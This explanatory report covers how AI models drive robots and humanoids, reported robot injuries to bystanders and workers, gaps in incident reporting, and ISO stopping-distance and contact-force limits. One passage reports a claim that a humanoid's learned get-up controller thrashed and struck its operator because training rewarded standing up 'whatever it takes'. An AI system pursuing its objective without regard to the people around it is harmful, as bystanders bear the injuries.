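# AI agents that control robots and drones near people: collision, stopping and human override

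## What is an embodied AI agent, and how does it move a body?

An embodied AI agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that senses its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out through a physical machine such as a robot arm, a delivery cart, a walking humanoid or a drone. An embodied agent's mistake is a movement, which may hit a person before anyone can intervene, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no physical effect until somebody acts on it. Work on this problem draws on two fields that developed separately: research on AI models, whose behaviour is hard to predict exactly, and the engineering of industrial machines, which traditionally starts from behaviour that an engineer can specify in advance.

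*Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes an embodied AI agent as a loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns the action into motor commands, and the movement changes what the sensors measure next. The loop has built-in weaknesses. A camera image can show a cup's shape but give little clue to its weight or how slippery it is. Objects may also move while the computer is working, so a target that was right when the camera took the picture may be wrong when the robot's hand arrives.

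### Agents, scripted robots and remote control

Most robots at work today are not agents in this sense. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, counts a robot as autonomous if it can perceive, decide and act without human control. That excludes the large majority of industrial robots in use. A typical one is a factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times, following a path that an engineer programmed. In teleoperation, a remote operator makes the decisions, often using the robot's cameras and a virtual-reality headset, and the robot copies the operator's movements.

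Many products mix these modes. 1X's home humanoid NEO does basic chores alone, and a 1X employee can steer it through the rest. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) has a human operator control its factory robot AIR at the start of every job, and trains a model on the recordings until the robot can do the task itself. The company says this typically happens within a month, and the operator stays on call afterward. Rivière and Denain note that Boston Dynamics' container-unloading robot Stretch is autonomous only while unloading, and an employee has to bring it to the right spot.

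When a robot hurts someone, the repair it needs depends on which kind of control failed. A video of a humanoid striking a bystander doesn't show whether an AI model wrongly estimated the distance, a stored routine ran while someone was too close, or a remote operator saw the scene late because of a poor connection.

### One instruction, from words to motors

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of AI models for robots, on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot built by Apptronik. The robot is told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". It walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and sets the can in the bin.

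In the full system, such a request first reaches an embodied reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans the steps of a task and talks with people. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base model, so ER 2 is closely related to the models behind chatbots. It takes in text, images, video and audio but outputs only text, so it cannot turn a motor by itself. It splits the request into steps, such as "walk to the table" and then "pick up the watering can", and passes each step in plain words to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movement commands.

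*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on an earlier generation, gives an example of how finely a task can be split. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the reasoning model looks up the weather forecast and instructs the VLA to pack the rain jacket. The VLA splits that step into pieces of a few seconds each, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe, and can split those into motions as small as closing the gripper.

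The reasoning model also decides when a step is finished, with uneven accuracy. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it assigns a video frame to the correct fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time. It is better at identifying when a particular event occurs, such as the point at which to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. These are the company's own figures from video tests. A one-second error hardly matters when a robot is using a watering can, but a person walking past covers more than a metre in that time. Parada mentions tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, or roughly one decision every second or two.

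The VLA has to be much faster, and large neural networks are slow. Engineers get round this with action chunks, which are short series of future movements that the network computes at once and the robot carries out while the network computes the next series. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on the first generation, describes a VLA whose larger part ran in a data centre and answered in under 160 milliseconds, while a smaller part ran on the robot. About 250 milliseconds passed between the camera image and the resulting chunk. The robot received 50 commands a second, so the delay spans about a dozen commands. The motion looks smooth and reactive, but each chunk is based on an image that is already about a quarter of a second old when the chunk begins.

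Some set-ups plan much further ahead. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini Robotics On-Device, a version that needs no network connection, on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Each chunk covered 1.6 seconds, and the VLA made a new plan only after the robot had finished the old one. At an assumed walking speed of half a metre per second, the robot would travel 0.8 metres before a new plan could respond to someone who had just stepped into its path. Any faster reaction has to come from another part of the robot.

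The low-level controller sits below the VLA. It is fast software that turns movement commands into motor currents and keeps the machine balanced. On the G1, the VLA sent target angles for the arms and hands, along with a walking velocity and a heading, and the controller calculated how every joint should move. A humanoid needs quick corrections because it is dynamically stable, meaning it stays upright only through continuous powered adjustment. The research humanoid in *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) updates its whole-body movement 50 times a second and corrects individual joints 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the Californian manufacturer's account of its own humanoid, reports 200 updates a second for the network that sets joint targets and 1,000 a second for balance and contact.

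This layer has traditionally been conventional code, which an engineer could read line by line. Figure replaced 109,504 lines of it with a neural network of ten million parameters, trained entirely in simulation, and the G1's whole-body controller was also learned. An assessor can no longer find out how such a robot will catch its balance by reading the program, and has to test the robot instead.

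### Where the safety controller sits

A separate safety controller belongs outside this chain. It is conventionally a simple computer or relay circuit, wired to the emergency stop button and to sensors such as a laser scanner, and it can stop the motors whatever the AI has commanded. Because it has few inputs and fixed logic, engineers can estimate how often it will fail dangerously. A controller is safety-rated if it is designed and assessed to keep that failure rate below a stated limit.

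Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends that robot builders use a reasoning model to recognise when a request asks for something unsafe, low-level controllers to avoid collisions and limit force, and functional safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. In the company's tests, ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person came near. But the terms in ER 2's model card forbid using the robotics models for safety-critical work, including in settings where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A stop triggered by ER 2 is a useful extra precaution, but a builder who relied on it alone would breach those terms.

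### General-purpose models at the controls

Robot models and ordinary language models differ less than their names suggest. *Gemini Robotics* reports an experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model that had not been fine-tuned on robot movements. The researchers put ten recorded demonstrations of a task into its prompt, and the model wrote out a path for the robot's grippers. It scored 51% in simulation. The version with extra training in spatial reasoning scored 65%, both in simulation and on real robots. The researchers still saw inherent limits for dexterous work, because a general model needs intermediate steps to turn its reasoning into movement.

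Those scores date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what current models can do. Researchers have since moved on to newer models. For example, *Embodied First Exam* (2026) cites a study of robot manipulation with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. Companies mostly use general models as planners in their products. Rivière and Denain report that Figure connected its robots to OpenAI's models for planning, and that Elon Musk has described Grok, his company xAI's model, as the future orchestration layer for Tesla's humanoid.

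According to Hansen and Xu, in Google's demonstration with Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, ER 2 had Spot fetch a snack by calling functions the robot already had, such as navigation and arm movement. A planner that works this way can do only what the functions allow. If they include a speed limit and obstacle avoidance, a bad plan can still send the robot to the wrong place, but it will travel at a safe speed. If they give direct access to the joints, safe movement depends far more on the model.

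### Bodies and roles

How a robot behaves after a stop depends on its body. An arm bolted to a floor or bench has a limited reach, and a fence can keep people out of its range. A wheeled base rolls to a halt and stays there, and Embodied AI gives stability as a reason for putting AIR on wheels. A four-legged robot can usually lower itself to the ground. If they lose power, a walking humanoid falls over and a flying drone falls out of the air.

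These machines work near people in several roles. A home robot tidies and folds laundry, a care robot supports an old or ill person and may have to touch them, a reception robot greets visitors, a delivery robot shares pavements and corridors, and a security robot patrols and may approach strangers. Factory workers can get training and know where the machine will be. A child in a living room or a pedestrian on a pavement is a bystander, someone who neither operates the robot nor agreed to work with it. Bystanders can't be relied on to keep clear or to know where the stop button is.

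### How far deployment has gone

Conventional industrial robots far outnumber humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, counted five million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and more than 600,000 installations that year, according to Market Business News, which cited the federation's September 2026 report. Humanoid production is catching up quickly. China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expects to pass 100,000 for the full year, an official of its industry ministry said in October, according to Global Times. That would equal about a sixth of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2025. The production figures don't show how many of these humanoids run an AI agent or how many work near the public.

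Autonomy has advanced furthest in robots whose task is to get from one place to another. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain found that autonomous robots were delivering food in several cities and carrying goods in warehouses, while most tasks that involve handling objects remained in the laboratory. The exceptions often operate away from people, so their success is weak evidence of how a robot would perform in a kitchen. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows thousands of kinds of goods, works in a zone without humans. In a ten-month pilot at the carmaker BMW in South Carolina in 2025, a Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, and BMW put up additional safety barriers and partitions, as Market Business News reports.

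There is less evidence about robots in the home. 1X takes pre-orders for NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promises on its order page that the first deliveries in the United States will be in 2026. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that they would come at the end of the year. The factory is already producing robots, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, and customers outside the United States will wait until 2027 at the earliest. In one of the first trials by a journalist, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person with a headset was steering it throughout, so the trial is evidence about the body and the remote link, not the AI.

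Figure tested an AI agent, Helix 2.5, by sending its humanoid robot into 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes that were not used in training. The robot had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. In results published on 17 September 2026, Figure reported that it completed the whole task in 56% of trials. A comparison model with the same task-specific training, but without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, managed 9%. Gulf News points out that these are company figures without independent peer review. The difference is good evidence that the pretraining helps a robot cope with unfamiliar rooms. Completion rates don't show how often the robot bumped into things or how it would have responded to a toddler at its feet.

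### Failed tasks and dangerous failures

An agent's success rate does not measure its safety, which safety engineers describe in terms of hazards, harm and risk. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a swinging arm, a gap in an elbow joint that could trap a finger, or a full watering can above an electrical socket. Harm is the injury. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, so a frequent light knock and a rare crushed hand can both call for action.

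Gao and colleagues describe a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an outdated idea of where the cup was, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late. When the cup is on a table, the result is a failed task, but the same late movement beside somebody's face could be a dangerous failure, meaning one that exposes a person to harm.

An example with invented numbers shows why a higher task success rate may not make a robot proportionally safer. Suppose a home robot attempts ten tasks a day and fails at 44% of them, as in Figure's trial, or about 1,600 failures a year. If one failure in 10,000 injures somebody, each robot causes an injury roughly every six years, and a fleet of 100,000 causes about 16,000 a year. Raising the success rate to 99% would cut failures to about 37 per robot each year, but injuries would fall by the same proportion only if dangerous failures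 declined as fast as harmless ones. This estimate also excludes injuries during successful tasks. For example, the robot could put the watering can in the right bin but knock over a child on the way.

A protective device can also fail dangerously. A scanner that stops the robot when nobody is there loses the owner some time, but if it no longer detects people, the robot may keep completing its tasks for months, with nobody noticing the fault until someone walks in front of it.

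## How have robots near people hurt them so far?

Between November 2025 and June 2026, humanoid robots in China hit at least six people in accidents reported in the press: three children, an elderly spectator and two men who appear to have been working with the machines. The worst known injury is the loss of four teeth. In most of these cases, the robot's movement was controlled by a person with a remote, a stored routine or both. No account shows an embodied AI agent deciding for itself what to do, so the accidents are better evidence about robot bodies, operators and crowds than about AI models.

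### Collisions during normal movement

On 12 November 2025, a robot moved forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, knocking out four of her teeth, while she was visiting the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, with her kindergarten class. According to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*, a staff member was controlling the robot with a remote, and a museum official said that the operator "did not properly judge the safe distance". A manager at the company that ran the show told the magazine China Newsweek that the robot was a Unitree product (中国新闻周刊, *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, but nobody produced any.

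Accounts differ on what the robot was doing. The family said the children were watching a performance. Local officials told reporters that staff were still adjusting and rehearsing a show that had not yet opened, according to *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报). The officials' version is also worrying, because it puts a kindergarten class within kicking range of a robot under test. The museum announced the official opening of its humanoid exhibit a month after the accident. The museum was still putting on robot shows in late August 2026, when the operating company said it had settled with the family.

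A similar kick on 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, became far better known. A humanoid was performing kung fu at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, Xinjiang. *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (2026), from the Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline (星岛头条), reports that the robot advanced along a carpet while punching and kicking, turned and kicked a boy of about six in the abdomen, then stopped and backed away. NDTV, which cites Shanghai Daily for the location, identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 and reports that the boy was not seriously injured. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* describes the robot as "likely" a G1 and notes that nobody has established the exact cause of the kick.

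The reports disagree mainly about how the robot was controlled. Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報) reports in *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026) that the park's manager was operating it. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, describes a programmed routine and a child who was in the wrong place when the robot kicked. Both may be right, because an operator can press a button to start a stored kick, which the robot then completes whether or not somebody is in the way. If that happened, the boy's safety depended on the operator looking around before pressing the button, because there was no barrier to keep children back.

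In March 2026, a dancing humanoid robot hit a child in the face with its arm at a shopping mall in Shaanxi. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. Its summary *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) attributes the injury to inadequate safety measures and "AI malfunction", and adds that the robot did not detect the child and kept dancing. If the dance was a stored routine with no check for people, the robot may have worked as programmed. Repairing it would then not prevent another injury, and the operator would need a barrier or a sensor that can stop the dance.

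In Chengdu in February 2026, a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path during a show and moved toward the crowd. 中国新闻周刊 reports that it knocked over an elderly spectator, who suffered soft-tissue bruising. In Asia Business Daily's account of what seems to be the same accident, witnesses said the spectator ran into the robot while trying to get out of its way. A safe distance has to allow for people who move toward the robot by mistake. Neither account explains why the robot left its path.

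A person can also control a robot remotely by having it copy their movements. In December 2025 a G1 was doing this when it kicked an engineer, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). Futurism describes what looks like a video of the same incident, in which a man performs martial arts moves and the G1 imitating him kicks him in the groin. The robot copied his kick well but didn't allow for him standing within reach.

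Other incidents caused alarm without a known injury. At a Tianjin festival in February 2025, a Unitree H1, a larger humanoid than the G1, moved suddenly at a spectator who had held out a hand. OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) calls this an attack and attributes it to either a programming or a sensor error. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*, reports that a humanoid pulled a student into an unexpected hug at a university event in Xi'an in April 2026, and staff had to pull the robot away. A robot can also harm someone without touching them, which limits on contact force cannot prevent. TVB's *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) mentions an elderly woman in Macau who went to hospital after a robot startled her.

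Fortune (2016) reported that a 300-pound (136 kg) wheeled security robot ran over a toddler in a Californian shopping mall in July 2016. The boy's parents said that the robot kept moving after it hit him. Its manufacturer, Knightscope, said that he had run backward into the robot and that it had stopped. The robot was patrolling by itself, so the case is more relevant to autonomous machines than most of the humanoid accidents are. Such disputes are hard to settle when the manufacturer holds the sensor recordings.

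Falling prices are part of the background to the show accidents. The price of one leading manufacturer's humanoid had dropped to 99,000 yuan, or roughly $14,000, by 2025. An amusement park manager, whom 中国新闻周刊 quotes under the pseudonym Huang Nan, said that anyone who could afford a robot could enter the business, and that a complete beginner could easily learn to use the remote. Huang's park uses four regular operators, bans large, fast movements when the robot interacts with children, and clears the crowd before any big move. But he said the industry has no common standard, so such precautions are voluntary.

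### Falls, and movement after a fall

A humanoid robot can hurt people by falling on them, and some can also hurt people by thrashing after they fall. In early 2026, a Unitree G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd in China, and a man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it. The robot hit the floor, thrashed its arms and legs, and struck him in the nose. Futurism reports that video of the incident later shows him squatting with a nosebleed.

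The most detailed explanation comes from Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for Booster Robotics, a rival manufacturer. He blames the way Unitree trains its robots to get up, which is reinforcement learning. In this method, software tries out movements in simulation and is scored on the results. Chen says the G1 learned to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". If the score rewards standing up and the simulation contains no people, the software loses no points for a kick that would break somebody's nose. The explanation is plausible, and Futurism notes that fallen G1s often thrash in other videos, though not always. But it comes from a competitor's apparent employee and isn't based on an examination of the robot's logs.

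If Chen is right, this is the recorded humanoid accident in which a learned controller most clearly contributed to the injury. The controller's only task was to get the robot upright, and it was doing that when the robot hit the man, so this was not a case of an AI agent misunderstanding a task.

A more worrying failure happened at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, although no one seems to have been hurt. A humanoid lost its remote connection during a demonstration, then fell and thrashed on the floor while engineers struggled to shut it down (Abdulrahman, 2026, *Robot Runs Wild After Remote Failure At Beijing World Robot Conference*). A columnist for Mint writes that staff had to pin it down to switch it off, which put them within reach of its limbs, as the man with the nosebleed had been.

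Both writers say the connection was lost before the fall in the Beijing incident, but neither shows that this caused the fall or names the manufacturer. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) reports several malfunctions, including thrashing, during preparations for the conference and the World Humanoid Robot Games, and mentions only property damage. It may describe the same robot or a different one.

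Some humanoid robots have simply fallen over. Asia Business Daily reports that XPeng's Iron toppled forward at its first public demonstration on 31 January 2026. Open's *It came for the gold, found the judges instead* describes a weightlifting humanoid that stumbled into the judges' table at the Games in August. A similar fall in a narrow hallway could be more dangerous, because a person walking next to the robot might have no room to move away.

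### A near miss in a lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure, whose humanoid robots tidied homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He had warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", according to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025). He says that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to reach the market quickly (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

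Gruendel also alleges, according to Futurism's summary, that a robot suddenly malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a deep gash in the stainless steel door. Figure denies his claims, says it dismissed him for poor performance and intends to contest the suit, according to the news aggregator Allmind. None of these accounts reports a court finding for either side, so both the force and the malfunction remain allegations.

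If the punch happened as Gruendel describes, it was a near miss, an event that would have injured someone if they had been standing in a slightly different place. The public learned of it only because an employee sued. Safety engineers value near misses because these events usually outnumber injuries and can reveal the same fault before anyone is hurt.

### What factory robots have done

Industrial robots have a much longer record, which includes deaths. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched official records of fatal work injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78% of the deaths, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance.

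Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen did a similar search of severe injuries that employers had reported to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. They found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and mostly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mainly caused leg and foot fractures. The injuries differ because a stationary robot's arm can trap a hand against a workpiece, while a wheeled platform hits people near the ground.

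An OSHA case from 5 February 2019 illustrates the usual circumstances. A worker who was troubleshooting a laser went inside the machine and closed the interlocked door, and the robot arm hit the worker and ruptured their intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. An interlock is a switch that normally prevents dangerous movement while a door is open. Closing the door allows the machine to run again, because the switch detects only whether the door is shut, not whether anyone is inside. It is unclear from the brief entry whether the arm was already moving or started unexpectedly. Maintenance workers guard against an unexpected start by switching off the power and locking the power switch so that nobody else can turn the machine on.

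We can learn little about AI from these industrial figures, because most of the robots were conventional machines following programmed paths, and the people they hurt were workers, not passers-by. But in both the 2019 accident and the Urumqi kick, a person was inside the space a machine needed for its movement, and nothing that could stop the machine detected them. The boy in Urumqi entered that space just by standing too close to a carpet, whereas a factory worker has to deliberately pass a fence and a door.

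The mix of injuries also depends on what the robots do. The humanoids in the recent reports mostly danced, fought or walked, so they kicked people and fell over. None of the reports involves a humanoid crushing somebody's hand or dropping a load on them. This is weak evidence that home robots won't cause such injuries, because they will regularly close drawers and lift pans.

### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

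The injury rate for these robots would be the number of injuries divided by the hours they spend moving near people, but neither number is known. Suppose ten injuries were reported in a year. If 5,000 robots each spent 200 hours near people, a million hours in total, the rate would be one reported injury per 100,000 hours. If 50,000 robots each spent 1,000 hours, the rate would be one per five million hours, which is fifty times lower. If only one injury in ten were reported, the true rate would be ten times higher in both cases.

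The amount of time robots spend near people is also changing quickly. 中国新闻周刊 cites a market estimate that robot rentals in China were worth about one billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed ten billion in 2026. If the hours near people grew in proportion, we would expect ten times as many accidents even if each hour were as dangerous as before. A rise in the number of alarming videos therefore can't show whether robots are becoming more or less dangerous.

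The count of injuries is also distorted, because press coverage depends more on striking video than on how badly someone was hurt. The Urumqi boy was reportedly unharmed beyond the pain of the kick, yet newspapers and broadcasters outside mainland China were covering his case within two days. The Xiangyang girl lost four teeth, and her case took more than nine months to attract wide attention. An accident with no onlookers, in a warehouse or a living room, may never become public. Reporters also struggle to get answers. When the newspaper Dahe Daily phoned the Urumqi park, the person who answered hung up, 星岛头条 reports.

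Volunteers and organisations have built registers to fill the gap, but they mostly depend on the same news reports. The Machine Record requires two independent sources for a case based on news reports, or a single document from a regulator or court. This keeps out rumours but also excludes accidents that only one local paper covered. The OECD monitor includes more incidents, but its AI-generated summaries describe robots such as the G1 as AI systems even when a person may have been steering. Counting its entries as failures of AI agents would therefore greatly overstate the number of such failures.

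In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered manufacturers and operators of automated cars to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system had been active within the 30 seconds before impact. Companies must report a qualifying crash even if nobody filmed it. Because of the 30-second window, they must also report qualifying crashes in which the system handed control to a person just before the collision. A humanoid robot's operator may also take over at the last moment, which raises the same question of who was in control. NHTSA's crash reports don't include the distance driven, so researchers need mileage from another source to calculate a crash rate.

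No comparable system covers robots near the public. US employers must report a worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye to OSHA, but this rule does not cover members of the public, such as a child hit by a robot in a shopping mall. In China, experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 have called for accident reporting and safety assessments for robots in malls, schools and tourist sites. In Hong Kong, a lawmaker asked in June 2026 whether developers would have to keep records of their robots' algorithmic decisions, which would help investigators establish what had controlled a movement. According to TVB, the technology secretary replied that the government would monitor developments and act as necessary.

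## How do speed, distance and force decide whether contact injures?

Engineers have two ways to let a person share space with a moving robot. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot keeps far enough away to stop before it touches anyone. In power and force limiting, it may touch people, but only slowly and softly enough to stay below injury limits. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) described both methods in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and in 2025 moved most of it into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot installations. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formula for the separation distance is now a binding part of that standard, while the table of contact limits remains guidance.

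The evidence comes from tests with industrial arms, laboratory pendulums and volunteers, not from AI agents. The physics also applies to robots that AI agents control, because the severity of an impact depends on the speed, mass and shape of what hits the body, regardless of whether an AI model or a stored routine chose the movement.

### Stopping before contact

The protective distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop in time. It is the sum of five lengths:

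S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z

S_h is how far the person travels before the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot travels before its brakes act, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves toward them at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to brake to a stop at a constant rate, and C and Z together add 0.2 metres. The table compares a robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds with one that reacts in 1 second.

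| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel (S_h) | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08 m |
| Robot's travel before braking (S_r) | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.00 m |
| Robot's braking distance (S_s) | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Reach and measurement error (C + Z) | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective distance (S) | about 1.1 m | about 3.4 m |

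A large model that has to notice a person in a video stream could plausibly take one second to react, since ER 2's average timing error was about that long. A robot that relied on such a model would have to stop whenever someone came within 3.4 metres. In many living rooms, it would have to stop whenever anyone was in the room. Even with the quarter-second delay between image and movement in Google's first-generation VLA, the robot would need a separation of about 1.5 metres.

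Industrial arms can react much faster. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to the UR10e, a common factory arm, with a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping time of 100 milliseconds, and gets 0.236 metres before any allowance for the sensor. This looks too low, because it combines the arm's top speed of 5 m/s with a stopping distance of 0.05 metres. An arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s over 100 milliseconds travels 0.25 metres, which would raise the total to about 0.44 metres.

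The person's speed matters as much as the robot's. When no sensor measures how fast people are moving, the standard assumption is 1.6 m/s, the speed of a walking adult. For a child running at 3 m/s, the distance in the first column would increase by more than half a metre.

Many installations use zones instead of calculating the distance continuously. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a green zone where the robot runs at full speed, a yellow one where it slows down, and a red one where it stops. A slower robot covers less ground before it brakes and needs less time to stop. In the example, halving the robot's speed to 0.5 m/s with the same brakes reduces the distance from 1.1 to 0.7 metres.

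The method fails if the sensor can't see the person, for instance when they are behind a door or an open cupboard. It also assumes that a robot stays still once it has stopped, but a walking humanoid may not. And it rules out any task that involves touch, such as helping someone out of a chair.

### Making contact harmless

A bump and a squeeze can injure in different ways. In a bump, which ISO calls transient contact, the person can recoil and the force lasts less than half a second. In a squeeze, or quasi-static contact, the robot presses a body part against something solid and the force continues as long as the motors push. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), reproduces the ISO limits. The limit for the chest is 140 newtons in a squeeze, roughly the weight of a 14 kg object, and twice that in a bump.

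Engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the flesh and has stiffness k. The robot's mass, m_R, arrives at speed v, and the person's mass, m_H, is at rest. The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed, which is when the force on the body is greatest.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the limit from the energy at that instant. Because momentum is conserved, the shared speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). Subtracting the energy of this shared motion from the robot's original energy gives the energy stored in the spring:

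½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

Physicists call μ the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F² / 2k. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its limit, gives the highest safe speed:

v = F / √(μk)

For a bump to the chest, the DGUV guide gives a force limit of 280 N and a stiffness of 25 N/mm. If 40 kg of the person's body takes part in the collision and the robot's effective mass is 12 kg, the reduced mass μ is 9.2 kg and the highest speed within the limit is about 0.58 m/s, less than half a normal walking pace. At that speed the tissue absorbs about 1.6 joules, the energy of a one-kilogram bag of flour falling 16 centimetres. Doubling the assumed body mass to 80 kg lowers the speed only to 0.55 m/s.

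ISO's specification derived the same formula by assuming that the robot and the person do not bounce apart, as *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary because any rebound happens after the force peaks.

The robot's effective mass is harder to determine. ISO's rule adds the load to half the mass of the moving parts, so 12 kg could be an arm with 20 kg of moving parts carrying a 2 kg object. The true value depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow. An almost straight arm is much harder to push back along its length than sideways. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the ISO rule was often too cautious, but it can underestimate the mass in some poses and permit a dangerous speed.

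If a wall prevents the person from recoiling, the reduced mass rises to the robot's full 12 kg. The safe speed is then 0.51 m/s if the 280 N limit applies to the first blow, or 0.26 m/s if the 140 N limit does. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) sets out four ways to read the specification for a sudden impact on someone who can't move away. DGUV reads it to mean that the first peak must stay below the bump limit and the continuing force below the squeeze limit.

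A slow arm with strong motors can still crush a hand, so the robot must limit the force its motors apply as well as its speed. DGUV adds that a trapped person must always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes. Otherwise, a robot that stops may keep the hand trapped.

Engineers also check the result by having the robot hit a fixed device that imitates the relevant body part, using a spring and a pressure-sensitive film. The 2025 standard requires such measurements where a robot relies on limited contact force, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

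### Where the limits came from

Early robot researchers borrowed injury measures from car crash tests, including the Head Injury Criterion, which scores a blow by how strongly and how long it accelerates the head. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, note that two papers from 2004 entered the acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity. Because the criterion raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, the error inflates a score about 300 times. Crash measures were also designed for severe injuries, whereas a worker who shares a bench with a robot may get bumped repeatedly.

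ISO's limits address pain and slight injury. The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study that slowly pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults until the pressure became painful. DGUV notes that the limit is the third quartile of the recorded thresholds. About three-quarters of those thresholds were therefore below the limit, so a robot that complies with it may still cause many people slight pain.

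The force limits have a weaker basis. They come from a review of 180 publications and aim to keep any injury below the mildest grade on a scale used in trauma medicine. The doubling for brief impacts also comes from the literature. Behrens, a co-author of the later tests, has said plainly that nobody had verified these numbers on people: Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, describe experiments by the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF that set out to do so. Between 2015 and 2019, the institute struck more than 100 volunteers of working age with a pendulum. The results differ sharply from the current limits:

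| Body part | Current limit for a bump | Limit from the pendulum tests |
|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 280 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 80 N |
| Forearm muscle | 320 N | 170 N |
| Fingertip | 280 N | 410 N |
| Forehead | none given | 130 N |

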